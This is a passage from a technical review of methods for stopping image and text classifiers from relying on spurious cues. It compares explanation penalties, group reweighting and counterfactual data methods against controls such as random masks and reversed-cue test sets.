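Both the penalty and the altered copies need someone to identify the wrong reasons. Tao and Shokri (2025), in *Machine Learning from Explanations*, argue that it is much easier to identify the right reason than to list every mistake a model might make. People can also point out the right reason while labelling the data, before there is a model to inspect for mistakes. Tao and Shokri think developers who already know about a spurious cue should simply remove it from the data.

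There are two proposed reasons why explanation penalties disappoint. First, explanations can be poor evidence of what a model uses to make its predictions. Second, the gradients of the prediction loss and the explanation penalty can point in opposite directions. The updates then partly cancel, and the network learns slowly or settles on a bad solution.

Their own method avoids both problems by alternating between two steps. In the first, the network trains on the labels as usual. In the second, the system blanks out everything except the region the annotator highlighted and records the features the network's convolutional layers extract from what is left. It then adjusts a small extra layer, placed just before the classifier, so that the features from the full image resemble those from the highlighted region. The second step changes only this layer, so it can't undo what the convolutional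 layers learned from the labels.

One experiment used simple drawings in which foxes have triangular heads and cats have round ones, with highlights on the part of the head that distinguishes them. After training on 50 drawings, the networks classified bare triangles and circles, which tested whether they had learned the intended rule. Networks trained with the new method got 77.2% right on average, compared with 58.7% for labels alone and 61.6% for the gradient penalty. With 1,000 drawings, the new method scored 91.6%, labels alone 84.6% and the gradient penalty 82.2%. The new method also scored highest in tests with planted coloured or white squares, but the datasets were small and mostly synthetic.

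Whether right reasons are easier to give than wrong ones depends on the task. Tao and Shokri also used photographs of two blue bird species that differ mainly in beak size, so a birdwatcher can highlight the beak. But in the sugar beet study, the wrong reason was easier to mark. Tao and Shokri acknowledge that their method can't force a model to use only the right reasons.

Removing a known cue from the training data has a drawback too, because the network may still react to the cue in use, in ways nobody has tested. Random replacements keep the cue in the data but break its link to the correct answer, so the network can learn to ignore it.

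### When group labels are enough

If developers can name a cue, they may not need anyone to mark its location. They can record whether it appears in each example and combine this with the class to form groups, such as waterbirds on water and waterbirds on land. Two common methods use these groups. Group DRO gives more weight in training to the groups with the highest loss. Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR) trains the network normally, then retrains only its last layer on data with equal numbers from every group. DFR assumes the network has already learned the right features but gives them too little weight.

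DFR and Group DRO both work well with enough examples. A comparison in *SAGE* (2026) lists their worst-group accuracies as 92.9% and 89.9%, respectively, on Waterbirds, a standard dataset in which the background usually but not always matches the bird. DISC, which needs no group labels, reaches 88.7%.

A group label also takes less work than a mask, and it can identify a cue that has no separate location in the image. For example, an annotator can't draw a box around the size of a cell or the colour cast of a microscope slide without including the evidence that matters.

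But these methods need examples in which the cue is missing or indicates the wrong class. Masks don't require such examples, which Heo and colleagues consider their main advantage in fields such as medical imaging. In a training set like the chest-drain X-rays, where the cue always matches the class, Group DRO and DFR have no such examples to give more weight to. A developer could still mask the drains and alter them.

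Heo and colleagues also tested Group DRO, which had worst-group accuracies of 28.1% on the digits, 58.0% on the leaves and 58.5% on the skin lesions. They called the comparison unfair because a mask contains more information than a group label. The skin-lesion groups did record the patch, but the groups for the digits and leaves were just the classes and contained no information about the cue, so the comparison was even less fair on those two datasets.

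*Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) describes two methods that try to infer the groups. SSA learns to predict the cue from a limited number of group labels, while GIC does so by comparing the training set with a second dataset in which the groups have different proportions. Either can then pass its inferred groups to Group DRO.

Inferring the groups becomes unreliable when the smallest ones are tiny. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) tried to find the groups by clustering attribution maps. The clusters were almost perfect when the cue was the brightness of a plain background. When the cue was a watermark of varying strength, only 20% of the images assigned to one small group belonged there. When the cue was a person's gender, they found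 no usable clusters.

### Altered images judged by a teacher

*Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025) presents a newer method, counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), that needs neither masks nor group labels. An image generator alters a training image just enough to change the classifier's answer. A teacher, ideally a human expert, compares the two images and decides whether the correct answer has changed too. If it hasn't, the classifier must have responded to something irrelevant, so the system adds the altered image to the training data with the original label.

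Suppose a classifier for smiling faces has learned to rely on a watermark that is usually bolder on pictures of smiling people. When the generator tries to turn a serious face into a smiling one, it may only make the watermark bolder. The teacher sees that the person still isn't smiling, so the altered picture becomes a training example of a serious face with a bold watermark, the combination that was scarce. CAIPI makes similar examples, but a person has to mark the watermark first, whereas the teacher in CFKD only has to recognise a smile.

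The altered image thus serves as the explanation, and it can reveal cues that a heat map would hide. Bender and colleagues used the method on microscope images of ovarian follicles, which contain developing egg cells. The classifier was meant to distinguish early follicles from growing ones by the number of cell layers around the egg, but growing follicles also tend to be larger. Before correction, the generator changed the classifier's answer by altering the follicle's size, and afterwards it did so by altering the cells.

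The teacher's answers also help developers decide when to stop. Bender and colleagues measure how often the teacher agrees that an altered image has changed class, instead of relying on validation accuracy. This rate should rise as the classifier stops using irrelevant features.

In 2026 Delzer and Bender compared CFKD with other methods under deliberately difficult conditions. Most of their datasets had 1,000 images, with only ten in each of the smallest groups. The table shows the average group accuracy (%), which is the mean of the accuracies on the four combinations of class and cue. DFR and Group DRO had the true group labels.

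| Task and cue | Uncorrected | DFR | Group DRO | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square; background brightness | 51.1 | 52.1 | 61.3 | 94.5 |
| Smiling; strength of a watermark | 51.3 | 57.5 | 56.3 | 79.6 |
| Blond hair; gender | 72.7 | 73.1 | 73.0 | 79.1 |
| Cancer in tissue; hospital, cue tied to both classes | 55.3 | 63.2 | 72.6 | 78.7 |
| Cancer in tissue; hospital, cue tied to one class | 75.4 | 81.8 | 81.0 | 75.4 |
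| Follicle stage; follicle size | 72.5 | 82.7 | 79.2 | 83.9 |

DFR did poorly on several tasks because it had only 32 images for retraining, eight from each group. The networks had already memorised nearly all of them, so there was almost no error left to learn from. Delzer and Bender note that separate images for retraining would probably have helped. On the follicles, where DFR had 93 images per group, it came within about a point of CFKD.

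CFKD had the highest average group accuracy on six of the nine datasets in the study, though Bender is also one of CFKD's developers. It can also work when a group is empty, because it generates the missing combinations. But on one version of the cancer task it produced no gain, and accuracy on the worst group fell from 42.1% to 36.2%. The second-best method overall, a penalty on the network's internal response to the cue, beat CFKD on two datasets, so these results don't show that changing the data is always better than penalising a model's reasons.

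The choice of generator strongly affects accuracy. With the preferred generator, average group accuracy on the first version of the cancer task rose from 55.3% to 78.7%, while three alternatives in the 2025 study left it unchanged or lowered it. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) keeps the correction procedure but replaces the generator.

In most of these experiments, the teacher was a second network trained on data without the spurious correlation. A developer who had such data could train the original classifier on them directly. Bender and colleagues tested a human teacher only on the images of squares, and the human's answers improved the classifier. With a teacher that answered at random, the classifier did no better than chance, so the gain came from the human's judgements and not just from having more images. Delzer and Bender generated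 four altered images for each original, so a person replacing their second network would have had to judge about 4,000 pairs for a dataset of 1,000 images.

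## The sceptical case: a corrected explanation need not mean a corrected model

An explanation penalty lowers a score computed from a model's explanations, on the assumption that this also corrects the model. Sceptics raise three objections. Accuracy can rise for reasons unrelated to what the annotator marked. Attribution maps can improve while the model performs no better on new data. And a model can achieve a low penalty under the explanation method used in training while other methods still highlight the spurious cue.

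### When random marks work as well as human ones

In visual question answering, a model answers a written question about a photograph. Many such models make little use of the photograph. If the answer to most training questions about the colour of a banana is "yellow", a model can learn to say so from the question alone. The VQA-CPv2 dataset exposes this weakness, because the common answers to each type of question differ between its training and test data.

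Two methods from 2019, HINT and SCR (Self-Critical Reasoning), each raised accuracy on VQA-CPv2 by eight to ten percentage points. HINT rewards a network for ranking image regions by importance as people do, and SCR penalises a network when an unimportant region affects the correct answer more than an important one does. Accuracy apparently rose because the networks had started to rely on the right regions.

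Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, checked this by giving the same network meaningless scores. They inverted the human scores, so that the regions people had ignored counted as the most important. They also tried random scores, either fixed or redrawn on every pass through the training data. The table gives test accuracy in percent.

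| Marks used in training | HINT | SCR |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 40.1 | 40.1 |
| Human | 48.2 | 49.1 |
| Inverted | 48.0 | 49.2 |
| Random, fixed | 48.1 | 49.1 |
| Random, redrawn on every pass | 48.1 | 49.2 |

The results showed no statistically significant difference between the four kinds of marks. The networks also succeeded and failed on mostly the same questions. A network trained on human marks and one trained on meaningless marks were both right or both wrong on 89% to 92% of the test questions, while each agreed with the ordinary network on only 81% to 86%.

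Accuracy on the training data fell from 84.0% with ordinary training to 73.9% with HINT and human marks. On VQAv2, a dataset where the common answers stay the same in the test data, HINT lowered accuracy on held-out questions from 64.4% to 61.3%. Shrestha and colleagues concluded that both methods worked by weakening the network's tendency to give common answers, which helps only if the common answers change in the test data.

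They tested this idea with a penalty that uses no marks at all:

```
L = BCE(P, correct answers) + BCE(P, 0)
```

P is the list of the network's scores for all possible answers. BCE is binary cross-entropy, which treats each answer as a separate yes-or-no prediction. The second term treats every answer as wrong, including the right one. Applying this loss to a fixed 1% of the training data gave a test accuracy of 48.9%, about as good as HINT and SCR.

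The penalty contains no information about the images. For an answer that is correct with probability q, the loss is −q·log p − (2 − q)·log(1 − p), which is smallest when the score p equals q/2. A network that minimised the loss perfectly would halve all its scores without changing how it ranks the answers. The gain presumably came from disturbing associations that the network had already learned.

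The human marks did affect the networks' reasons somewhat. Shrestha and colleagues counted a correct answer as properly grounded if the region with the most influence on it was among the three that people had rated most relevant. Networks trained on human marks did better on this measure than those trained on meaningless marks. Even so, only 29.8% of correct answers with HINT and 19.8% with SCR were properly grounded.

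### Marks that did matter

Shrestha and colleagues showed that human judgement did not explain the success of two methods on one dataset. Later researchers have found conditions in which human annotations do matter.

*VisFIS* (Ying, Hase and Bansal, 2022) repeated the random-marks test on a new method, and this time the gains disappeared when the marks were random. The method adds four terms to the usual loss. These train the network to answer correctly given only the relevant regions, to give an uncertain prediction given only the irrelevant ones, to assign irrelevant regions no weight in its attribution map, and to make that map resemble the human marks overall. On one dataset, the method beat both ordinary training and the best earlier method by up to 4.7 points on test data whose answer frequencies differed from those in the training data.

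The result shows that a network can learn something from human marks, but not that correcting explanations is what worked, because the first two terms train on altered inputs and involve no explanation. Ying and colleagues also compared individual predictions and found that those with sensible-looking explanations were more often correct, but only when the explanations were also faithful.

A different reply is that the marks in earlier experiments were often wrong by the time they reached the network. Many question-answering networks receive a list of objects from a separate detector instead of pixels. If the detector has mislabelled the cow, training can't direct the network to it. Reich and Schultz (2024), in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, found that the detector had correctly identified all the relevant objects for only 30% of their training questions.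 Researchers also usually match human marks to objects by position alone. This selected an average of 5.4 objects per question, but only 2.6 of them also had the right content.

Reich and Schultz inserted the missing objects into the training data and matched marks by content as well as position. They then tested the networks on questions for which the detector had found everything relevant and whose answer frequencies differed from those in training. Accuracy is in percent.

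| Method | Usual training data | Corrected training data |
|---|---|---|
| No marks | 55.9 | 62.5 |
| HINT | 54.8 | 64.2 |
| SCR | 56.1 | 64.3 |
| VisFIS | 57.6 | 68.8 |

With the usual data, HINT did slightly worse than no marks. With the corrected data, all three methods helped, and VisFIS added 6.3 points. Keeping the inserted objects but going back to matching by position lowered the accuracy of VisFIS from 68.8% to 66.4% and that of HINT from 64.2% to 63.4%, which is the most direct evidence that the marks matter.

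These questions came from GQA, a dataset whose questions refer explicitly to labelled objects. Reich and Schultz found no consistent benefit on a second dataset, which had everyday questions and heat maps of where people looked. They suggest that it is much less clear which objects are relevant to such questions. Their corrections also relied on complete labels for every image, which developers rarely have.

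### Better maps without better generalisation

If a wrong explanation indicates that a model has learned a wrong rule, models that generalise better should have better attribution maps. Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2021) expected to confirm this in *Saliency Is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, but found little sign of it in medical images.

They built two sets of chest X-rays in which the link between a spurious cue and the diagnosis was reversed between training and testing. The first task was to detect an enlarged heart. In training, 90% of the patients with the condition came from a Spanish dataset and 10% from an American one, and in testing these proportions were reversed. The masks covered the edges of the image, where the two datasets visibly differed. The second task was to detect pneumonia, and the cue was the direction from which the X-ray was taken.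 Here the masks covered everything outside the boxes that experts had drawn around signs of the disease.

The researchers compared five corrections. The simplest was to train on images with the masked pixels shuffled. Two others also used the shuffled copies. One penalised differences between the network's internal activity on the original and on the copy, and the other trained the network to make its activity on both indistinguishable to a second network trained to tell them apart. The last two were gradient penalties, the 2017 loss and GradMask, which penalises the gradient of the difference between the two class scores.

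To measure how well each map agreed with the experts, they selected its brightest pixels, as many as the relevant region contained. The overlap score is the area these pixels share with the relevant region, divided by the total area the two cover. The table shows results on the reversed test data, with overlap scores for input-gradient maps.

| Training method | Heart: AUC | Heart: overlap | Pneumonia: AUC | Pneumonia: overlap |
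|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Shuffled pixels | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| Matched internal activity | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| Second network | 0.68 | 0.36 | 0.62 | 0.10 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| 2017 penalty | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.11 |

On the pneumonia task, matching internal activity raised the AUC from 0.20 to 0.68 but slightly reduced the overlap. GradMask produced the best maps but an AUC of 0.49, no better than guessing. Someone who chose between these networks by their maps would have picked the wrong one. On the heart task, shuffling the pixels gave the highest AUC but slightly worse maps than ordinary training.

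Viviano and colleagues had seen the opposite in an artificial task, where networks with better maps also had higher AUCs. The networks had to tell images with one cross from images with two, and a small box in a corner indicated the right answer during training and the wrong one in testing. A mask could cover the box completely, but the direction of an X-ray changes the appearance of the whole chest, so a network could still detect it inside the region that the experts had marked as relevant.

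This weakens the case for judging a model by its maps more than it weakens the case for training with masks. The ordinary network had an AUC of 0.20, which means that it usually ranked healthy patients above sick ones, because it followed the reversed cue. GradMask's AUC was 0.49, about the level of chance, so it removed most of that error even though the network still couldn't recognise pneumonia. None of the pneumonia networks had a good map. An overlap of 0.17 leaves most of the brightest pixels outside the experts' boxes, so the experiment did not include a model with a fully corrected explanation.

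The 2017 penalty did badly on both tasks. One possible reason is that the gradient of the summed log probabilities is zero when the model is undecided between two classes, as in the earlier logistic example. GradMask uses the difference between the class scores, so its penalty does not vanish in that case.

Corrections can also make a model worse when there is nothing to correct. When the researchers trained on X-rays with no link between the site and the disease, the ordinary network reached an AUC of 0.93 on the heart task, but matching internal activity lowered it to 0.63. They cautioned that their samples were small and that the differences between training and test data were unusually large.

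### Showing the model only the object or only the cue

The X-ray researchers had to infer what the networks relied on from their maps and test scores. In 2026 Dembinsky and colleagues used images that allowed a more direct check. They pasted pictures of clothing onto photographs and added one of three cues: a coloured square in the corner, a type of background, or a tint over the whole image. In the most extreme setting, the cue matched the class in 95% of the training images. After training, they showed each network the clothing alone on a plain background, and then the cue alone. A network that has stopped using the cue should do well on the clothing alone and no better than chance on the cue alone.

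They tested the four terms of VisFIS separately. The two that act on attribution maps raised the share of each map that fell on the clothing by up to 14 points on average, but had only small and inconsistent effects on what the networks could do with the clothing alone or the cue alone. Training on extra copies of the images with everything except the clothing blanked out produced the most reliable change. It worked best for squares and backgrounds and less well for the tint, which also covers the clothing. The terms that act on maps were more competitive for the tint.

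The part of VisFIS that contributed most in this test was a method of changing the data. Dembinsky and colleagues compare the result to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good guide once people optimise it directly.

In one case, the combined loss seemed to succeed by every measure except the faithfulness of the network's explanation maps. The cue was a coloured square that matched the class 95% of the time. Accuracy rose on test images with random squares. The network got better at recognising clothing alone and worse at using the square alone, and its maps moved onto the clothing. The researchers then deleted pixels in the order of importance given by each map. If a map is faithful, the answer should change quickly when the most important pixels are deleted first, and more slowly when the least important are. By this test, the maps had become less faithful. The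 researchers interpret this to mean that the explanation had moved further towards the clothing than the network had.

Less faithful maps don't always mean a worse model, though. The uncorrected network's maps could score well on this test because they highlighted the square the network was using. When the background cue was strong, training on the blanked copies made the network rely more on the clothing but lowered the faithfulness score for all six explainers in the study.

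### Six methods and three explainers

Examining a corrected model with several explainers can show whether the correction appears only in the explainer used to make it. Friedrich and colleagues did this in a benchmark of six methods, first posted in 2022. Three of the methods penalise wrong reasons, as the 2017 loss does, but each measures them differently, with input gradients, Grad-CAM or influence functions. The others are CDEP, which also uses a penalty, HINT, and CAIPI, which changes the data instead.

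Two of the datasets were Decoy MNIST and Fashion-MNIST with the same grey squares. The third contained photographs of skin lesions, some with coloured patches. The researchers removed images with patches from its test set. Every training image had a correct mask. The table shows test accuracy in percent, averaged over five runs.

| Training method | Decoy MNIST | Decoy Fashion-MNIST | Skin lesions |
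|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no squares in the data | 98.8 | 89.1 | – |
| Ordinary | 78.9 | 58.3 | 88.4 |
| Gradient penalty | 98.8 | 89.4 | 88.1 |
| Grad-CAM penalty | 97.4 | 78.6 | 88.4 |
| Influence-function penalty | 99.1 | 87.6 | 80.3 |
| CDEP | 97.1 | 76.7 | 87.9 |
| HINT | 96.6 | 58.2 | 87.7 |
| CAIPI | 98.9 | 87.7 | 87.5 |

On the digits, every method restored most of the lost accuracy, and the gradient penalty brought it back to the level of a network trained without the squares. On the clothing, HINT had no effect. Friedrich and colleagues suspected that rewarding the network for using the right region was not enough to stop it from using the wrong one.

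No method raised accuracy on the skin lesions, but this may reflect the test as much as the methods. Overall accuracy can hide a change in a small group, and the gradient penalty did raise worst-group accuracy on similar images in later tests by Heo and colleagues and by Ghitu and colleagues.

To compare explanations, the researchers introduced the wrong-reason score, which is the percentage of the cue's area that an attribution map highlights:

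```
wrong-reason score = highlighted pixels inside the mask / all pixels inside the mask
```

They set negative values in the map to zero, rescaled the rest to run from 0 to 1, and counted a pixel as highlighted if its value exceeded a threshold, such as the average over all the test maps. A grey square has 16 pixels, so a score of 25 means that the map highlights four of them. The network may still use the square when the score is zero, because a weak response can fall below the threshold.

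These are the scores on Decoy MNIST, where lower is better:

| Training method | Input gradients | Grad-CAM | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 23.1 | 38.7 | 59.8 |
| Gradient penalty | 0.0 | 13.3 | 32.1 |
| Grad-CAM penalty | 11.9 | 1.5 | 33.3 |
| Influence-function penalty | 2.0 | 15.2 | 37.7 |
| CDEP | 15.0 | 27.8 | 37.9 |
| HINT | 11.9 | 46.8 | 53.8 |
| CAIPI | 7.3 | 14.7 | 36.9 |

After training with the gradient penalty, gradient maps no longer highlighted the square, but LIME still highlighted about a third of it. With the Grad-CAM penalty, the Grad-CAM score fell almost to zero, but the gradient score fell only to 11.9. Friedrich and colleagues described this as overfitting to the explainer used in training. A developer who checked the result with that explainer alone would overestimate the correction.

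They reply to the sceptics that the scores also fell on explainers not used in training. After the gradient penalty, the Grad-CAM score dropped by about two thirds and the LIME score by almost half. A change that affected only gradient maps would not have lowered these scores.

CAIPI's results strengthen this reply. Its loss doesn't use explanations, yet it left scores of 14.7 on Grad-CAM and 36.9 on LIME, slightly higher than those left by the gradient penalty. The remaining highlights are therefore poor evidence that the penalty corrected only the explanation. Some may be errors by the explainers. In one example, Grad-CAM did not highlight the square even for the ordinary network, whose accuracy shows that it relied on squares.

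The skin lesion results are harder to interpret. The Grad-CAM penalty cut the Grad-CAM score from 35.2 to 0.9 and the LIME score from 63.6 to 34.7, while accuracy stayed at 88.4%. Friedrich and colleagues took the lower scores as a sign that the method worked even though accuracy didn't improve. A sceptic could argue that the explanations improved but the networks' behaviour didn't change. The benchmark cannot show which interpretation is right, because it did not test the lesion networks on images with the patches moved or reversed.

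### Arbitrary, partial and late masks

Friedrich and colleagues also ran their own version of the random-marks test. Their "arbitrary" masks covered a small rectangle at the top or bottom edge of each image, which contained neither the square nor the digit. In another test, "incomplete" masks covered only half of what they should have. The table shows the change in accuracy on Decoy MNIST, in percentage points, compared with ordinary training.

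| Training method | Correct masks | Incomplete masks | Arbitrary masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient penalty | +19.9 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Grad-CAM penalty | +18.5 | +9.5 | −4.2 |
| Influence-function penalty | +20.2 | +17.2 | −22.1 |
| CDEP | +18.2 | +17.9 | +17.8 |
| HINT | +17.7 | +17.7 | +4.1 |
| CAIPI | +20.0 | +6.7 | +0.3 |

CDEP improved accuracy by almost the same amount whether the masks were correct or arbitrary. Arbitrary masks also helped on the clothing images, raising accuracy by 12.2 points, compared with 18.4 for correct masks. Shrestha and colleagues found the same pattern for HINT and SCR. Testing CDEP with correct masks alone would not have revealed it. The gradient penalty and CAIPI, however, needed masks in the right place.

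The influence-function penalty lost 37.3 points on the clothing images when it was given arbitrary masks. Friedrich and colleagues think its training collapsed into guessing. An annotator who sometimes marks the wrong thing could seriously damage a model trained this way.

Most of the methods worked nearly as well with half a mask as with a whole one. CAIPI was affected most, because its altered copies still contained the other half of the square, which still revealed the answer. The Grad-CAM penalty lost about half of its gain. On the clothing images, HINT gained 21 points from incomplete masks and nothing from correct ones, so its results there seem too unstable to support any conclusion.

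The researchers then limited the number of masks. The gradient penalty needed masks for only a few dozen of the 60,000 training images to overcome the squares, while CAIPI needed considerably more.

Finally, they trained networks normally for 50 passes through the data before starting the correction. This is closer to real use, since people usually discover a cue after a model has learned it. Four of the six methods restored the lost accuracy, the exceptions being CDEP and the influence-function penalty. With the gradient penalty, accuracy dropped sharply before it recovered, which the researchers attributed to the penalty's settings.

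### A text classifier that satisfied one explainer

The clearest case of a correction that showed up in only one explanation method comes from text classification. Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, trained a language model to classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. An added loss term rewarded the model for explanations that gave weight to the words that justified the label.

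They tried three explainers in this loss term, and the scores from attention in the top layer changed most. Attention weights determine how much each word contributes to the next step of the network's computation. This explainer covers only the last of many layers, and by then the network may already have mixed information from other words into the ones that receive attention.

The researchers scored each explainer by the chance, in percent, that it ranks a justifying word above another word. Training raised the score for top-layer attention from 35.6 to 78.6. The score barely changed for a method that multiplies each input by its gradient (50.7 to 50.6) and for DecompX, which follows each word's contribution through all the layers (58.5 to 58.4). One of the other explainers rose modestly, from 59.0 to 64.5. The network had met the new requirement almost entirely in the layer where the loss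 measured it.

The model nonetheless did better on reviews from other sources. On one set of longer film reviews, its F1 score, a measure of accuracy that gives both classes equal weight, rose from 91.0 to 93.1. Much of the improvement came from fewer bad training runs. As with the random marks in visual question answering, the extra loss term helped without making the model rely noticeably more on the marked words.

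Ferreira and colleagues could change what the model relied on, but only with a stricter method. In one version they used attention rollout, another of the three explainers, which combines attention across all the layers, and required the explanation loss to stay close to the lowest value they could reach. The score for attention rollout rose from 27.9 to 89.1, and the DecompX score rose from 58.5 to 76.9 even though DecompX was not part of the loss. But accuracy fell, with F1 dropping from 94.4 to 91.1 on test sentences like those in training and from 91.0 to 89.6 on the longer film reviews.

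Superficial changes are therefore less likely to satisfy an explainer that covers the whole network, but this model got worse when it was made to follow the marks closely. The marks may be part of the reason, because the researchers used a heuristic to generate them for the training sentences. The few words marked as justification may also not be enough to classify a review. These marks specified what the model should use, whereas annotators in the image experiments marked a cue it should ignore and left it free to use everything else. Enforcing the marks strictly here also suppresses any useful word they leave out.

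### The 2026 study of gender classification

Besides the gradient penalty described earlier, Satriani and colleagues tested CAIPI and a hybrid of the two methods, with one, three or five altered copies of each selected photograph, starting from either uncertain or confident predictions. With two explainers, this made 22 corrected versions of one network.

Several versions focused much more on the person in the photograph. The researchers measured this with the Dice score, which is twice the area shared by the map and the person, divided by the sum of their two areas. In the best case, CAIPI raised the score from 0.32 to 0.50, but that version got only 66.1% of the test photographs right, compared with 74.6% for the uncorrected network. Corrections based on confident predictions usually worked better than those based on uncertain ones, which fits the concern that searching for uncertain cases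 can miss a cue that makes the model confident.

Only two of the 22 versions were more accurate than the uncorrected network. The researchers cite the best, a CAIPI version with 75.4%, as evidence that a better focus need not reduce accuracy. But the test set had only 257 photographs, so chance alone could move an accuracy near 75% by about five points in either direction, and the best of 22 attempts will tend to look good partly by luck. The CAIPI version's gain of 0.8 points over the uncorrected network amounts to two photographs, or perhaps only one, because the two accuracies correspond to whole numbers of photographs out of 118, not 257.

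The difference in fairness could also be noise. Women made up 53.8% of the uncorrected network's errors and 52.0% of the errors in one of the more balanced versions. With 257 photographs and an accuracy of about 75%, the network makes around 65 errors, so a shift of two percentage points is little more than one photograph. The drops in accuracy of eight to ten points are harder to dismiss as noise.

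The researchers in this study simulated user feedback with ready-made outlines of the people in the photographs, which are more precise than anything a user would draw by hand. The outlines included clothing, so the corrections could not stop the network from using clothes as a cue, even though stereotyped clothing was one of the biases they hoped to reduce.

The design also makes it hard to tell what the gradient penalty achieved. Satriani and colleagues judged each corrected network with the same explainer they had used to correct it. They did not try meaningless masks, and they had no test photographs in which the background cues no longer worked.

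### What a convincing study needs

A study of explanation feedback should include a run with meaningless feedback, in which the masks match the real ones in size and number but cover neither the cue nor the evidence. If accuracy rises just as much, the annotators' judgement did not cause the gain. Shrestha and colleagues also recommend reporting accuracy on the training data, because a model that has learned to look at the right things should do well on the test without a large drop in training accuracy.

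The researchers should then check the corrected model with an explainer that was not used in training. It should work on a different principle, because Dembinsky and colleagues found that improvements from a gradient penalty carried over well to other gradient-based explainers but much less to LIME and other methods that remove parts of the input. The results are easier to interpret alongside those of a model corrected with altered data, because explainers can highlight a cue to some extent even in that model, whose loss gave it no reason to produce misleading maps.

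The most important control is test data in which the cue no longer predicts the answer. Researchers can remove the cue, randomise it or reverse its link to the answer. Removing it is often easiest, but a model may also treat a missing cue as evidence. If only benign skin lesions have patches in the training data, for example, the model may take the absence of a patch as a sign of malignancy. Reversing the link gives the clearest signal. In Viviano and colleagues' pneumonia experiment, it lowered the ordinary network's AUC to 0.20, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing.

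All of this requires researchers to know what the cue is. In the skin-lesion experiment, Friedrich and colleagues knew about the coloured patches and so removed them from the test images. They noticed that the maps of a network trained to ignore the patches highlighted the dark corners of some photographs, a possible second cue that was still in the test set.

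## Can people notice a cue nobody told them about?

Explanation feedback can correct only what an annotator sees and recognises as wrong. In most of the experiments described so far, the researchers had planted the cue or already knew about it, so the masks covered it from the start. A radiologist checking a new detector has not been told which cues to look for. She has to see that part of a map is wrong and be confident enough to object.

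Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested this step on its own in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They imagined an engineer checking a network that detects knee arthritis from X-rays. The network relies on a hospital tag, but she doesn't know that. They asked whether explanations would lead her to the tag.

### Networks with a known fault

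To find out, the researchers needed networks whose faults they knew. They used X-rays of children's hands, which the network sorts into five stages of development, X-rays of knees, and photographs of ten dog breeds. They added a cue to the training images of one class, which was pre-puberty for the hand X-rays. The cue was a small hospital tag, a pattern of vertical stripes or a blur over the background.

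They then checked that each network relied on its cue. They took images without the cue that the network had assigned to other classes, added the cue, and measured the proportion that the network switched to the cue's class, called the spurious score. A network counted as faulty if it scored above 0.85, and as normal if it scored below 0.1 for every cue and every class. If the researchers pasted the tag onto 1,000 hand X-rays from other stages, a faulty network would move more than 850 of them to the pre-puberty class.

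Three measures compare attribution maps using structural similarity, a score for how alike two images look. The researchers treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. The known-cue measure compares a faulty network's map of an image containing the cue with an ideal map that highlights only the cue, so a high score is good. The unknown-cue measure compares a faulty network's map with a normal network's map of the same cue-free image. A high score is bad because the fault isn't visible in the maps. The false-alarm measure compares the two networks' maps of an image that contains the cue. A high score is also bad, because the normal network looks faulty.

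The table shows average scores on the hand X-rays for input gradients and three related explainers. SmoothGrad averages the gradients over noisy copies of the image, Integrated Gradients adds them up along a path from a black image to the real one, and Guided Backprop discards negative signals on the way back through the network.

| Explainer | Tag: known | Tag: unknown | Tag: false alarm | Blur: known | Blur: unknown | Blur: false alarm |
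|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradients | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.49 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.47 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.13 | 0.64 | 0.51 |

Someone who already suspected the tag could have used these maps to confirm that the network relied on it. The maps were much worse at showing the blur, even though the researchers knew exactly where it was.

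The explainers also highlighted the tag in networks that ignored it. When the researchers compared normal networks' maps directly with the ideal map for the tag, the scores were 0.46 to 0.61 on the hand X-rays and 0.73 to 0.81 on the dogs. An annotator who trusted such a map would mask a cue that the network wasn't using, and might think she had found the fault.

The unknown-cue scores are harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues conclude from them that the maps do not reveal a cue that nobody suspects. But for three of the four explainers, the scores for the tag were below 0.4, meaning that the maps of faulty and normal networks looked only weakly alike. The engineer could not use this difference because she has only one network and doesn't know what a normal network's map would look like.

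The researchers also tested two explainers that don't produce maps. The first, TCAV, measures how strongly a class depends on a concept, such as a wrist or a hospital tag, that a person defines with example images. It detected the tag and the stripes when tested for them, but did poorly on the blur. Its results for ordinary concepts did not differ significantly between faulty and normal networks, so testing only those concepts would not have revealed the fault.

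The second explainer uses influence functions to rank the training images by their effect on one prediction. For a test image with the cue, a faulty network's top-ranked images included more that also had the cue. But networks that relied on the tag also scored better than those that didn't on one quality check for such rankings, which counts how many of the top images belong to the same class as the test image.

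### An image without the cue

An explanation can be completely faithful and still hide the fault if the image doesn't contain the cue. A simple scoring rule shows why:

```
score = e + 4 · max(0, t − 0.5)
```

Here e is the evidence from the bones, and t measures how much the corner of the X-ray resembles the tag, from 0 to 1. If there is no tag, t and the second part of the score are both 0, and changing the corner slightly or deleting it has no effect. A gradient map and LIME would therefore both give the corner no weight, just as they would for a network that uses only the bones. If the tag is present, t is 1, the second part adds 2 to the score, and both methods highlight the corner.

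What the annotator finds therefore depends on which images she sees. If 1% of the images contain the cue, a random sample of 50 will include none of them about 60% of the time. Choosing the images the model is least certain about could make her even less likely to see the cue.

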